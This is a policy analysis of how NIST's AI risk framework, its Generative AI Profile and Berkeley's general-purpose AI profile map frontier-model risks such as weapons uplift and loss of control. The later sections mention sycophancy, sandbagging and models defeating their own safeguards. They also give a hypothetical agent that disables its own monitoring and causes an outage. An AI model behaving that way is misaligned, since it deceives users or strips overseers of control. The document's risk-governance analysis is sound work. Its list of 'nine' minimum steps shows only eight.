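# Mapping catastrophic and systemic risks of frontier AI models in NIST-style risk frameworks

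## How the NIST framework maps context and impact

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is a voluntary guide to finding, judging and handling the risks of artificial intelligence. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US Department of Commerce agency that develops measurements and technical standards, released it on 26 January 2023. It covers all AI systems, including frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time. The framework fits these models awkwardly because much of NIST's method starts from what a system is for and who will use it, but the harms that people fear most from frontier models (help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, damage spread across many institutions) are not tied to any one use.

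Congress ordered NIST to develop the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. According to NIST's overview page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, the agency's Information Technology Laboratory led the drafting, working with companies and public bodies through several drafts and workshops. NIST does not enforce the framework, and organizations may adopt as much of it as they like.

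The 2023 text is still current, though NIST is revising it. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to a notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023). Those deletions would probably affect a few of the entries below, such as the one on who sits on the mapping team, but they give no reason to change the definition of risk. NIST has also adopted "super intelligence", the current administration's name for AI in general. Its topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), last modified on 30 September 2026, still lists the AI RMF.

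The core of the framework has four functions. Govern covers an organization's policies, risk culture and accountability. Map establishes the context of a particular AI system and identifies its risks. Measure covers testing and tracking those risks, and Manage covers deciding which to treat first and how. According to NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), Govern applies throughout the other three functions, and most users start with Map once they have some governance in place. They then move back and forth between the functions as the system changes.

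The framework divides each function into categories and subcategories, which are short statements of an outcome. Map has five categories and eighteen subcategories. A companion document, the AI RMF Playbook, suggests actions for each subcategory. NIST describes the Playbook as neither a checklist nor a set of steps to follow in full. It contains much of the useful detail, including the advice on when to abandon a system.

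### Risk, harm and when to stop

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines risk as the "composite measure of an event's probability of occurring" and the magnitude of its consequences, which can be good as well as bad. NIST adapted the wording from an international standard, ISO 31000. For harms, risk depends on how bad the harm would be and how likely it is, but NIST does not specify how to combine the two. The usual choice is to multiply them, so that a 1% chance of losing $1 million counts the same as a certain loss of $10,000. Multiplying works tolerably for frequent, bounded losses and much less well for rare and enormous ones.

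The framework divides harms into three groups: harms to people, to organizations and to ecosystems. The first group covers individuals, communities and society, and NIST's fuller list of what can be harmed also includes the environment and the planet. A catastrophe is therefore within scope even if the developer loses no money.

NIST defines risk tolerance as an organization's readiness to bear risk in order to achieve its objectives. It lets each organization set its own limit, within the law and the norms of its sector, rather than prescribing one.

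A passage on setting priorities is a partial exception. NIST writes that where a system presents unacceptable levels of risk, development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner until risks can be sufficiently managed". It gives three examples: significant negative impacts are imminent, severe harms are actually occurring, or catastrophic risks are present. The third is the broadest because it doesn't require harm to be occurring or imminent. Since the passage covers development as well as deployment, a company would have to stop building the system, not just withhold its release.

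But the passage doesn't define a catastrophic risk or set a probability at which one counts as present. A one-in-ten chance of causing a pandemic would fit the wording, and arguably so would a one-in-a-million chance. Nobody outside the organization decides either, so a developer that follows the framework in good faith has to use Map to determine for itself whether a catastrophic risk is present.

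### The five categories of Map

**Map 1, context.** Under Map 1.1 an organization documents the system's intended purposes, its potentially beneficial uses, the laws, norms and expectations that apply in its context, and the settings in which people will deploy it. NIST lists what to consider along the way:

- the specific set or types of users, and what they expect
- possible good and bad effects of the system's uses on individuals, communities, organizations, society and the planet
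- assumptions and limitations concerning the system's purposes, uses and risks over its lifecycle
- metrics for the system and for testing it

NIST's *Map*, the Playbook chapter on the Map function, also suggests asking whether a method without AI would be more trustworthy. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, singled out that suggestion as notable.

Under Map 1.5, the organization determines and documents its risk tolerances. In the Playbook, NIST suggests grading risks from negligible to critical and setting a maximum above which the organization will not deploy the system or will retire it early. The decision whether to proceed should be independent of anyone's financial or reputational stake in it. NIST adds that if "mapping risk is prohibitively difficult, a 'no-go' decision may be considered", which matters a good deal for frontier models. The remaining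 entries under context cover the mapping team's expertise, the organization's mission, the system's business value and the requirements it has to meet.

In **Map 2**, the organization categorizes the system by stating what task it performs and by what method, such as a classifier, a recommender or a generative model. It also records the limits of the system's knowledge, how people will use and oversee the output, and whether the tests and data are scientifically sound. NIST observes that narrower tasks are easier to map. Under the Playbook, teams also check for unplanned capabilities and revisit earlier steps if they find any.

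**Map 3, capabilities and costs.** The organization weighs the expected benefits against the costs of errors, including non-monetary costs. It also specifies the system's scope of application, the skills operators need and how humans will oversee the system. For costs, the Playbook prompts the organization to consider who or what could be harmed, when and how.

**Map 4** covers third-party software, data and models, including their legal risks and the controls on them. The Playbook usefully suggests that organizations treat a supplier that hampers the mapping as a sign of higher risk.

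**Map 5** covers impacts. Map 5.1 applies the definition of risk by having the organization document the likelihood and magnitude of each impact it has identified, whether beneficial or harmful. According to NIST, the evidence for these estimates can be how the organization expects people to use the system, how comparable AI systems have fared in the past, published reports of incidents, comments from people who did not build or deploy the system, or other data. The organization can use anything from a red-amber-green rating to a simulation or an econometric model, as long as it applies its scale uniformly to all its AI systems. Map 5.2 adds regular contact with the people the system affects, so that the team learns of unexpected impacts.

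By this point the organization should know enough to make an initial go/no-go decision about designing, developing or deploying the system. Under Manage, it decides again whether to proceed.

### A résumé-screening tool, from purpose to decision

A hypothetical hospital group receives 2,000 applications a year for clerical jobs, half of them from women, and wants software to rank the applicants so that recruiters see the most promising first.

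Map 1.1 is easy to fill in. The purpose fits in a sentence, the users are six recruiters, the setting is one employer in one country, and the most important law is employment discrimination law. The applicants have the most at stake, although they never use the system. Under Map 1.5, the group decides to reject any tool that forwards a group of applicants at less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group.

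Categorization reveals that the vendor trained its ranking model on the files of people whom employers had hired before, so the model predicts how closely applicants resemble earlier hires. NIST uses "hireability" as an example of a concept that nobody can observe directly, and advises teams to document the proxy they chose for it. This step also records the model's knowledge limits. Its training data included few people with foreign qualifications and few returning to work after a long break.

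Under capabilities and costs, the group lists the time saved for recruiters as the benefit and the good applicants whose files nobody opens as the main drawback. The alternative without AI is a short form listing each job's minimum requirements, which might work nearly as well. Under third-party components, the vendor refuses to describe its training data, so the group rates the risk higher.

For Map 5.1, the group runs the software on last year's applications. It forwards 30% of the men and 21% of the women, a ratio of 0.7. Among 1,000 women, about 90 fewer would reach a recruiter each year than at the men's rate. The likelihood of harm is close to certain, because the pattern would probably repeat in every hiring round. The magnitude is a lost chance at a job for about 90 women, and possibly a lawsuit for the hospital group. The group makes a no-go decision based on these findings.

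The vendor then removes a feature that penalized gaps in employment, and a second trial gives 29% and 26%, a ratio of about 0.9. The group goes ahead, on condition that recruiters read a random sample of low-ranked files every week. (A trial like this belongs to Measure as much as to Map, but NIST expects the functions to overlap.)

The 80% limit is somewhat arbitrary, and a trial of this size provides little information about small minorities among the applicants. Still, every entry is filled in. If the group has misjudged the tool, it should soon be able to see the mistake in its own hiring figures.

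### The same entries for a frontier model

Some entries are no harder to complete for a frontier model than for the ranking software. The company that trains the model can state its mission, describe its tests and list its suppliers.

The first difficulty in mapping a frontier model is stating its intended purpose. The same model drafts letters, writes software, answers questions about virology and, as an agent, carries out long tasks by itself. The developer can accurately enter "general assistance" as the intended purpose, but that description doesn't exclude any use. No one can work out from it which laws apply, what the setting will be or which tests would show that the system is fit for use.

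NIST knew about this difficulty. The Playbook's example of a badly bounded system is a large language model or open-ended chatbot that talks to the public, with "a large number of risks that may be difficult to map, measure, and manage". The Playbook suggests instead a chatbot for one task, with templated replies along a defined path. This is sensible advice for a hospital or a bank, but a frontier developer can hardly follow it, because it sells models that can do a broad range of tasks.

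The developer also has no known set of users. Some people use the model directly, and others use products that the developer's customers have built on it. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, and the developer has no list of users. A rough description of the typical user would be enough for most everyday harms, but it helps little with catastrophic ones, where the user who matters may be one person among many millions who secretly wants to make a pathogen. NIST warns that organizations should expect people to repurpose and misuse widely deployed tools, so a developer has good reason to list misuse as a risk, but it is hard to say who will misuse the model and how often.

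The third gap, the missing record of past harms, affects Map 5.1 most. Expected use reveals little about misuse. Past uses and incident reports involve earlier, usually less capable models. They are good evidence on common harms such as wrong answers or leaked personal data, but they contain almost no information about a harm that has never happened.

A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If ten million uses have passed without a serious incident, the standard 95% confidence upper bound on the incident rate is about three in ten million, which would still allow about 300 incidents over a billion uses. Even this bound assumes that the next model and its users will behave like the last, which the developer of a more capable model cannot take for granted. NIST makes the general point in its discussion of measurement that failing to measure a risk does not imply that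 the risk is either high or low.

The order of work also differs. The hospital group knew what it wanted the software to do before it bought any, whereas a frontier developer learns much of what its model can do by testing it after training. NIST lists the difficulty of predicting how large pre-trained models will fail among the ways AI differs from ordinary software. The Playbook's check for unplanned capabilities is close to a formality for a ranking tool, but for a frontier model it is one of the most important steps in the function.

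A developer can still fill in at least some of Map 5.1. Its list of evidence ends with "other data", which can include capability tests, expert judgment, and written scenarios of how a harm might unfold. The resulting numbers will be less reliable than a selection rate from 2,000 real applications, but a reader of the finished map may not be able to see the difference.

Risk tolerance is easier to fill in, at least formally, but a company's "readiness to bear the risk" is an odd measure when most of the people who would bear it have no connection with the company. The hospital's job applicants do not choose their risk either, although the law limits what an employer may accept on their behalf.

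Read literally, the Playbook's remark about prohibitively difficult mapping is a reason for the developer to stop. But "may be considered" is soft wording, and a developer could fairly reply that new technologies are always hard to map at first and that stopping means losing benefits, which Map counts as well as harms. The passage on catastrophic risks is stronger but harder to apply. With so little information about purpose, users and past harms, the developer may be unable to show either that a catastrophic risk is present or that it is absent, and the passage gives no rule for which way to lean in that case. NIST concedes that, while questions about risk tolerance remain open, there may be contexts where a risk management framework is "not yet readily applicable".

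### What developers and deployers can each see

Deployers, the organizations that put a model to use in a product or service, have much of the context that the developer lacks. In November 2026, for example, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, gave its examiners a framework for judging how banks use AI in work such as credit decisions, payments and fraud detection. The first component in OCC (2026) is "Defined Purpose and Permitted Use". A bank, like the hospital group, can fill that in because it knows its products, its customers and its legal duties.

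The bank also lacks information about the model. It usually has not seen the training data, may not know the results of the developer's most sensitive tests, and cannot see how other customers use the same model. According to NIST, developers often lack information about how people may use a system, and deployers may not recognize that their own use carries risks the developer never considered. The two may also measure risk differently, and the developer may not disclose its method.

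This division of labor can work for ordinary harms if each side shares what it knows. A bank mapping its customer-service assistant will look for bad advice to borrowers and is well placed to find it. The bank has no reason to ask whether the underlying model could help someone make a nerve agent, and little means of finding out. That risk comes from what the model can do, regardless of how the bank uses it, so it will be mapped only if the developer maps it. If the résumé tool also ran on a frontier model, the hospital group's map would be complete for its own purposes, but it would have only one line, under third-party components, in place of everything the model's developer could not fill in.

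It is still partly unsettled who should share what information about incidents, and with whom. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of 2 November, announced a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. The areas it lists for further work include sharing information about incidents and clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users. Both are directly relevant to Map 5.1, since its evidence includes incident reports.

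NIST uses profiles to adapt the framework to cases it fits badly. A profile applies the framework's functions and subcategories to a particular setting, technology or sector. A use-case profile covers one application, and NIST's examples are hiring and fair housing. A temporal profile describes how an organization manages its AI risks now or how it wants to manage them, and the organization can compare the two to find gaps. Cross-sectoral profiles cover models or activities common to many sectors, and NIST named large language models as a possible subject as early as January 2023.

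A hiring profile would suit the hospital group well because someone could work out most of its entries in advance. A frontier model needs a cross-sectoral profile, whose writers must describe risks without knowing how the model will be used. NIST published one in July 2024, the Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1), and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley have written a separate profile for general-purpose AI.

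## NIST's Generative AI Profile and its twelve risks

NIST wrote the Generative AI Profile on the president's orders. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, gave the agency 270 days to produce a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI, meaning models that create text, images, audio and other content. A public working group of more than 2,500 members contributed, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New Actions to Implement President Biden's Executive Order*. NIST released a draft on 29 April 2024 and took comments until 2 June. The final text, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), came out on 26 July, less than eight weeks later. (It has the same main title as the framework it adapts, so people usually call it AI 600-1 or the Generative AI Profile.)

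The working group covered only four topics: governance, pre-deployment testing, incident disclosure, and content provenance (establishing where a text, image or recording came from and whether AI made or altered it). NIST states that the suggested actions mainly address these topics. Catastrophic risk was not one of the four, which explains some odd entries under Map 5.1.

NIST's draft had more than 400 suggested actions, and its *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools* puts the final number at just over 200. The number of risks probably didn't change. The Department of Commerce announced 13 for the draft, but *Mitigating Generative AI Risks*, a summary of the same draft by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists 12, as does the final text. NIST also renamed the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons risk from "CBRN Information" to "CBRN Information or Capabilities".

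Oduro (2024), in *Without Accounting for Bias and Discrimination, AI Safety Standards Will Fall Short*, found that the actions on harmful bias, including those on involving several disciplines and on testing for discrimination, became less specific when NIST shortened the draft. Oduro, a policy analyst at the research institute Data & Society, accepted that such a long draft needed trimming but saw no excuse for trimming the actions on bias.

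### The list, and four ways to sort it

The profile covers risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. In NIST's order, they are:

1. CBRN information or capabilities: easier access to information or design help for weapons and other dangerous materials.
2. Confabulation: false content that a model states with confidence, often known as hallucination.
3. Dangerous, violent or hateful content, including encouragement of self-harm or crime.
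4. Data privacy: leaks, unauthorized use or de-anonymization of personal data.
5. Environmental impacts of the computing that models need.
6. Harmful bias or homogenization: discrimination, uneven performance across groups and languages, and outputs that are too much alike.
7. Human-AI configuration: people relying on a system too much, avoiding it without good reason, treating it as human or becoming emotionally entangled with it.
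8. Information integrity: misinformation, and disinformation campaigns.
9. Information security: easier hacking, and attacks on AI systems themselves, including on their model weights.
10. Intellectual property: copying of protected works, and exposure of trade secrets.
11. Obscene, degrading or abusive content, including synthetic child sexual abuse material and intimate images of adults made without their consent.
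12. Value chain and component integration: data, models and software from third parties that nobody has properly vetted or can trace.

The twelve risks in NIST's Generative AI Profile are of different kinds. Confabulation is something a model does, environmental damage is a harm, and poor vetting of suppliers is a condition that makes other harms more likely. NIST acknowledges this, explaining that some labels refer to an outcome and others to an object or a source.

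For a frontier developer, the list is still an improvement on the framework alone. Map 1.1 was little help because a stated purpose of "general assistance" rules out no uses. The developer can work through twelve risks without first settling what the model is for, and the first entry will make it consider weapons even if none of its customers would. The drawback is that a developer is likely to look less closely at risks that aren't on the list.

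NIST also describes four dimensions along which these risks vary. The first is lifecycle stage, from design through deployment to decommissioning. The second is scope. A risk may lie in an individual model or system, in one application of it, or in what NIST calls the ecosystem, beyond any single system or organization. NIST's example of an ecosystem risk is many employers or lenders relying on the same algorithm and so failing in the same way at once.

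The third dimension is the source of the risk. Some risks come from how developers design, train or run a model, some from its inputs and some from its outputs. According to NIST, many originate in human behavior, such as abuse or unsafe repurposing, and others in interactions between a person and a system. The fourth dimension is time scale. A deepfake can hurt its victim immediately, whereas disinformation may erode trust in public institutions over years.

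Where a risk falls depends on the model's architecture, training and data, how people use it, and how much access they have to it. Access matters a lot for frontier models because a developer that serves a model from its own computers can refuse requests or close accounts, but has neither option for copies that others run from published weights. The profile therefore gives organizations a reason to map a hosted release and an open-weight release of the same model differently.

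NIST doesn't classify each of the twelve risks along these dimensions. A footnote sorts them more simply into technical failures, misuse and effects on society, with some risks in more than one group. Nothing in NIST's scheme required it to omit loss of control, because the dimensions can describe that risk too. If a model resisted its developer's attempts to correct it, the source of the risk would be training, the effects could appear abruptly, and the scope could reach well beyond one organization.

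### How a risk leads to an action

The second and longer part of the profile consists of tables of suggested actions. Each table belongs to one subcategory of the AI RMF, and each action has an identifier, a description and one or more risk tags. In the identifier MP-1.1-004, for example, "MP" stands for Map, "1.1" for the subcategory, and "004" for the fourth action in that table. This action is to identify and document foreseeable illegal uses of the system that exceed the organization's risk tolerance. Its tags are CBRN information or capabilities; dangerous, violent or hateful content; and obscene, degrading or abusive content. A line under the table lists the people its actions concern, in this case those who deploy AI.

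An organization can use the tags to find actions that address a particular risk. If it is concerned about weapons, for example, it can look up the actions tagged CBRN, which make up about 30 of the profile's 212. The main practical effect of leaving a risk off the list is that organizations have to identify the relevant actions themselves. Loss of control has no tag, although a few actions relevant to it may exist.

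The Map function accounts for 39 of the profile's suggested actions. Fourteen of those are tagged for information integrity, four for CBRN, and none for confabulation or environmental impacts. The lack of confabulation tags is strange for a document about generative AI. The tables cover only nine of Map's eighteen subcategories. They list no actions under Map 1.5, where an organization sets its risk tolerance, or Map 3.5, which covers human oversight. NIST says it may add the missing subcategories later, and that the framework and its Playbook apply in the meantime.

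The first of the four actions under **Map 1.1** is to identify the system's intended purposes by considering whether its use is internal or external, whether its application is narrow or broad, whether anyone will fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular purpose), and what data sources it draws on. A frontier developer would accurately answer "external" and "broad", but those answers restate the problem with general-purpose models without reducing it.

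The second action is to document the expected and acceptable context of use, with help from experts in the relevant field and in its social setting. This includes considering assumptions and limitations, value to the organization, the intended environment, "observed usage patterns", social norms, and effects on individuals, public safety, democratic institutions and the physical environment. Observed usage is the helpful part because a developer that can't predict its users can at least study them after release, though a person planning an attack would try not to stand out. Despite the action's breadth, the profile tags it only with harmful bias and homogenization.

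The third concerns plans for measuring risk. NIST suggests that these plans cover past incidents, foreseeable misuse, assessors' biases, and overreliance on numbers. Considering overreliance on numbers is useful when rating a harm that has never happened.

The fourth, MP-1.1-004, suits frontier models best because it reverses the usual order of mapping. The organization starts with a crime and asks whether the model could help someone commit it, rather than starting with a purpose and asking what could go wrong. A developer can list "making a nerve agent" without knowing who would try it. However, the action appears in a table for deployers, most of whom can't test a model's chemistry capabilities. The table does cover the largest companies, since a developer that runs its own chatbot is also a deployer. The phrase "illegal uses" also assumes a human user, so it doesn't cover a model that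 acts against the wishes of everyone who runs it.

**Map 5.1**, on likelihood and magnitude, is the step that matters most for severe risks and the one to which the profile adds least. Its six actions are:

- apply testing and evaluation to content provenance, for instance by probing how someone could misuse the system to make synthetic data
- identify harms related to provenance, such as deepfakes, rank them by likelihood and potential impact, and judge how well provenance tools deal with them
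- consider telling users when they are dealing with generative AI, in light of the likelihood and magnitude of the risk
- decide which public feedback exercises to run first, based on existing estimates of risk
- look for unforeseen failures through adversarial role-play, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) or chaos testing
- describe the threats that arise when systems interact with, manipulate or generate content, including known weaknesses and how likely they are to cause trouble

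A developer might use this table to record how likely its new model is to help someone make a nerve agent. The second action ranks risks by likelihood and impact, as the developer needs to, but it applies to deepfakes and tampered content. The fourth, the only one tagged CBRN, relies on existing risk estimates, which the developer doesn't yet have. The fifth might well reveal a dangerous capability. But as under the original framework, the developer would still have to work out how to get from "the model gave correct instructions in a test" to a probability of harm.

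The reason is probably the working group's choice of topics. Three of the six actions are tagged for information integrity, and two of them directly concern provenance. Provenance deserves attention, but this is the one table about estimating impact, and its only action that involves ranking risks is limited to provenance.

The stronger material on weapons is under Govern 1.3, on risk tolerance. There NIST suggests setting minimum thresholds for approving a deployment. It also suggests that organizations write a test plan and response policy before they develop highly capable models, and periodically check "whether the model may misuse CBRN information or capabilities". (Read literally, the model is the one doing the misusing. This is presumably a slip.)

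Govern 1.3 also contains a changed version of the framework's passage on when to stop. It applies when "large-scale risks could occur", whereas the 2023 text requires catastrophic risks to be present. Almost any frontier model could meet this lower bar, but the response is also milder. The organization should reevaluate its risk tolerance and devise a plan to halt a system that poses unacceptable risk. The original passage remains in force, so developers now have two differently worded triggers, neither of which is defined.

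### Why weapons are on the list and loss of control is not

NIST says the profile focuses on risks that already had empirical evidence when it was written, and leaves out "speculative risks that may potentially arise" in more advanced future systems. It doesn't name the risks it left out, but loss of control was the most prominent candidate in 2024. NIST adds that updates may include more risks.

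There is a decent case for this rule. Most organizations using the profile are more like the hospital group with its résumé software than a frontier developer, and they would mostly have had to guess when filling in an entry on loss of control. Even a frontier developer would have struggled to give a defensible estimate of its likelihood in July 2024. NIST is a measurement agency, and people take its advice seriously partly because it doesn't ask them to measure things that nobody knows how to measure.

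Attention is also limited. Oduro had complained that standards were neglecting harms that already affect the public, and people who shared that concern were unlikely to welcome a thirteenth risk that had not yet harmed anyone. A general profile also doesn't need to cover everything, and NIST's AI Safety Institute published a separate draft on the misuse of powerful models, AI 800-1, on the same day.

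But NIST did not apply its evidence rule to the first risk on its list, CBRN weapons, which a strict reading of the rule would also have excluded. NIST opens its discussion of CBRN with "In the future". It then reports research in which language models gave minimal help with planning biological attacks beyond what a search engine offers, and concedes that existing tools lack some of the capabilities it describes.

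Researchers could study CBRN risk experimentally by giving one group a chatbot and another a search engine, then comparing their attack plans. The weapons themselves are also well understood. There was no comparable standard experiment for loss of control. CBRN risk was therefore easier to study, but this is little evidence of which risk is larger.

The executive order's definition of a "dual-use foundation model" covers models that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security. Its examples include weapons, cyberattacks and the evasion of human control through deception. NIST quotes the first part of the definition in a footnote but omits the part about these dangerous capabilities.

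The comments on the draft varied widely. NIST lists submissions from Amazon, the American Bankers Association, the music industry, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that works on the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, made the fullest argument for covering misaligned systems in *Comments on NIST AI 600-1, AI RMF* (2024). It mainly asked for a new category for misalignment, meaning that a system's objectives or behavior depart from what people intend.

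MIRI granted that the systems of the time lacked many of the capabilities that would make misalignment seriously dangerous. But it argued that the risk would grow with capability, that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were already monitoring it, and that milder forms had already appeared. It gave the example of sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they seem to want to hear. If sycophancy counts as misalignment, there was already evidence for the category in 2024. A skeptic could answer that flattering users is very different from escaping human control, and only weak evidence of that risk.

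NIST's draft included "misalignment or mis-specification of goals" under human-AI configuration. MIRI wanted to move that phrase to the new category and leave human-AI configuration with aversion to algorithms, over-reliance, anthropomorphism and emotional entanglement. The final definition of human-AI configuration nearly matches that shorter list, but NIST removed the phrase without creating the new category.

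Several of MIRI's smaller proposals fared better and appear in the final text. NIST doesn't credit them to anyone, but the wording is so close that MIRI's letter was probably the source.

| Subject and final action | What MIRI proposed | What NIST published |
|---|---|---|
| New domains (MP-4.1-008) | Warning systems for use in a new domain, for example after the system gains new information or capabilities | The warning systems, without the example |
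| Guardrails (MS-2.5-006) | Regular review, including of the original reasons for judging the system safe to deploy | Nearly identical |
| Circumvention (MS-2.6-007) | Regular tests of the system's own ability to get around safety measures | Regular tests of the system's vulnerability to circumvention |
| Deactivation (GV-1.7-001) | Protocols that allow people to switch the system off, even against strong incentives | The protocols, without the mention of incentives |
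| Intended use (Map 1.1) | Deciding whether the capabilities a use requires would make the system unacceptably dangerous | Nothing equivalent |

The most revealing difference is in the row on circumvention, where MIRI's version describes a model that may try to defeat its own safeguards. NIST's version describes weaknesses in the model, and its tags (CBRN and information security) suggest that the expected attacker is a person. A developer that follows NIST's published action will try to jailbreak its model (use prompts to get past its restrictions) but may never check whether the model would disable a monitor to finish a task.

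The last row would have helped with the basic difficulty of mapping frontier models, because MIRI's proposed action for Map 1.1 starts from what a model can do. A developer that doesn't know who its users are could still list the dangerous capabilities the model needs for its intended work and decide whether its security is good enough to contain them.

MIRI also objected to how organizations treat risks they can't measure. It wanted them to decide whether going ahead was safe, and not to assume that a risk is small because it is hard to measure. The corresponding action in the final text (MS-1.1-009) is to document the risks that can't be quantified and explain why. That record is useful, but the action doesn't include deciding whether it is safe to go ahead.

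*NIST seeks comments on draft AI guidance documents*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposed adding continuous monitoring of autonomous systems and built-in ways for human operators to intervene and take control to Govern 3.2. Neither is among the final actions there. The thread also criticizes NIST's evidence on weapons. The reassuring results came from a study by RAND, a research organization, and applied only to models accessed through a developer's own interface, not to models whose weights anyone can download.

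On balance, the evidence rule was reasonable for a first edition, as long as NIST kept it up to date. A rule that admits only demonstrated risks will always lag behind the technology, and the promised updates were supposed to make up for that. More than two years later, the July 2024 text is still the current version. The list is now out of date even under the evidence rule, because many of the "more advanced, future" systems it set aside now exist and researchers have gathered much more evidence on weapons uplift and the evasion of oversight.

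### The profile since 2024

The profile outlasted Biden's executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. In a 2026 keynote for an American National Standards Institute innovation summit, Schlenoff, a standards official of the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society, still listed the profile under guidance on generative AI, alongside two international standards from 2025. According to the same slides, no consensus standards yet exist for AI agents.

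The AI Action Plan of July 2025 orders NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework, but doesn't mention the profile by name. NIST would find it hard to leave the profile unchanged, however, because it reprints the framework's subcategories above its tables. Map 1.2, for example, calls for mapping teams that "reflect demographic diversity". The banned subjects are also more central to the profile than to the framework. One of the twelve risks centers on misinformation, and the entry on environmental impacts is largely about energy use and carbon emissions. If NIST made the same deletions in the profile, it would have to rewrite or retag a good part of Map, including up to half of the actions under Map 5.1. The deletions wouldn't affect the weapons entry, and the order doesn't require NIST to add loss of control.

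NIST has not published the revised framework. Its AI program page, updated on 30 September 2026, contains no announcement of it. The page mentions a draft method for evaluating AI systems, the TEVV-Athlon Framework, which was open for comment until 6 October.

The agency has meanwhile started on other profiles. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill et al., 2025), published as a preliminary draft in December 2025, adapts NIST's separate, older Cybersecurity Framework rather than the AI RMF. In April 2026, NIST released a concept note for a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, which would extend the AI RMF to that sector (*NIST AI RMF and Critical Infrastructure Profile*, 2026). Neither project is a new profile for general-purpose models, so AI 600-1 remains the closest thing to an official map of their risks.

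The profile's gaps matter more now that following it can help companies defend themselves against legal claims. Soon after the profile's release, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024) advised that companies adopting the profile's practices may be able to rely on them as a defense against claims of negligence, bias or intellectual property infringement. Texas has since passed the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), which lets a company cite its compliance with the profile in its defense.

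Such a defense has some substance for a risk on the list. A company accused over dangerous chemical instructions would want to show the test plan it wrote before developing the model, the results, and the threshold it set for release. The other side could examine those records and argue that the tests were poor. The company therefore has a reason to do the work properly, since it may have to produce the records.

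The profile works differently for a risk it omits. For example, an AI agent asked to speed up a logistics firm's network might switch off the software that monitors it and cause a long outage. If the developer had followed every suggested action that applied to it, it could truthfully say that it complied with the profile, even if it never tested whether the agent would interfere with monitoring. That test would have cost money without improving its compliance, and bad results might have helped the other side in a lawsuit by showing that the company knew of the danger. The profile is voluntary and NIST meant it as a starting point, but a company that thinks mainly about liability has reason to do no more than it suggests.

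The protection has limits. A defense helps only against a claim that someone can bring, and victims of a harm that the law doesn't prohibit have no claim, whatever the profile contains. The developer also couldn't fairly argue that NIST had examined loss of control and found it negligible, because NIST wrote that it had not considered speculative risks. An opponent could also point to the actions on finding unforeseen failures (MP-5.1-005) and identifying emergent risks (MS-3.2-001), and argue that a developer which ignored two years of published evidence had not followed them. That argument might succeed, but it depends on two very general entries, whereas if the profile listed loss of control, the opponent could simply ask for the test results.

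## Berkeley's profile for general-purpose AI

Berkeley's work on catastrophic risk began before NIST had finished the AI RMF. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett et al., 2022) contains draft text on catastrophic risks that NIST could insert into the framework. Anthony Barrett, Dan Hendrycks, Jessica Newman and Brandie Nonnecke wrote it while at the University of California, Berkeley. NIST had indicated that it was open to the subject but needed guidance specific enough to act on, and the four researchers assumed that the agency didn't have the resources to write it in depth.

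The Berkeley researchers required each of their suggestions to fit the risk processes that companies already use, to work even if another suggestion proved unworkable, and to remain usable for about ten years. Each also had to be measurable or "at least documentable". Accepting documentation makes the approach possible for frontier models, because an auditor can check whether a developer followed a procedure for investigating a harm even when nobody can estimate its probability. However, a developer can follow the procedure perfectly and still get the wrong answer.

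The suggestions covered misuse, catastrophic-risk factors in impact assessments, human rights, and the reporting of risks and incidents. For rating impacts, the authors used a scale from SP 800-30, an older NIST guide to risk assessment, and added factors that could lead to severe or catastrophic consequences for society. They put larger tasks on a roadmap for later, including a separate AI RMF profile for general-purpose AI, which they went on to write.

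Version 1.0 came out in late 2023, after more than 100 people had given feedback or otherwise taken part. Barrett, Newman and colleagues updated it to version 1.1 in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025). By then, Evan R. Murphy, Krystal Jackson, Nada Madkour and Deepika Raman had joined the original four authors. *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics*, an announcement from CITRIS, the research institute where Nonnecke works, called version 1.1 the "first annual update".

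The update added material on deception, job losses, and sandbagging, in which a model does worse on a test of dangerous capabilities than it could. It also included actions from AI 600-1, which NIST had published in the meantime. The authors changed most mentions of general-purpose AI "systems" to "models" because they were mainly addressing companies that train models rather than those that build products on them.

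The profile is intended for developers of large, state-of-the-art models. These include developers who publish their weights and those who keep a model for research or internal use, since anyone with access could still misuse it. Some of the guidance will also be useful to evaluators, regulators, and companies that build on someone else's model. Small single-purpose systems are out of scope, so the hospital group from the first section could ignore the profile unless its résumé tool ran on a general-purpose model.

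### Nine minimum steps

Barrett and colleagues give guidance for nearly every subcategory of the AI RMF, but single out nine steps as the "baseline or minimum expectations" for a developer:

1. Update the other steps at every go/no-go decision, especially before a major investment (Manage 1.1).
2. Take on the risk work that your organization is better placed to do than others (Govern 2.1).
3. Set thresholds for unacceptable risk (Map 1.5).
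4. Identify foreseeable uses, misuses and abuses, and their potential impacts (Map 1.1).
5. Identify whether the model could lead to significant, severe or catastrophic impacts (Map 5.1).
6. Use red teams to look for dangerous capabilities and other surprises (Measure 1.1).
7. Track important risks even if nobody can measure them yet (Measure 1.1 and 3.2).
8. Apply controls throughout the model's life, such as independent audits and staged release (Manage 1.3, 2.3 and 2.4).
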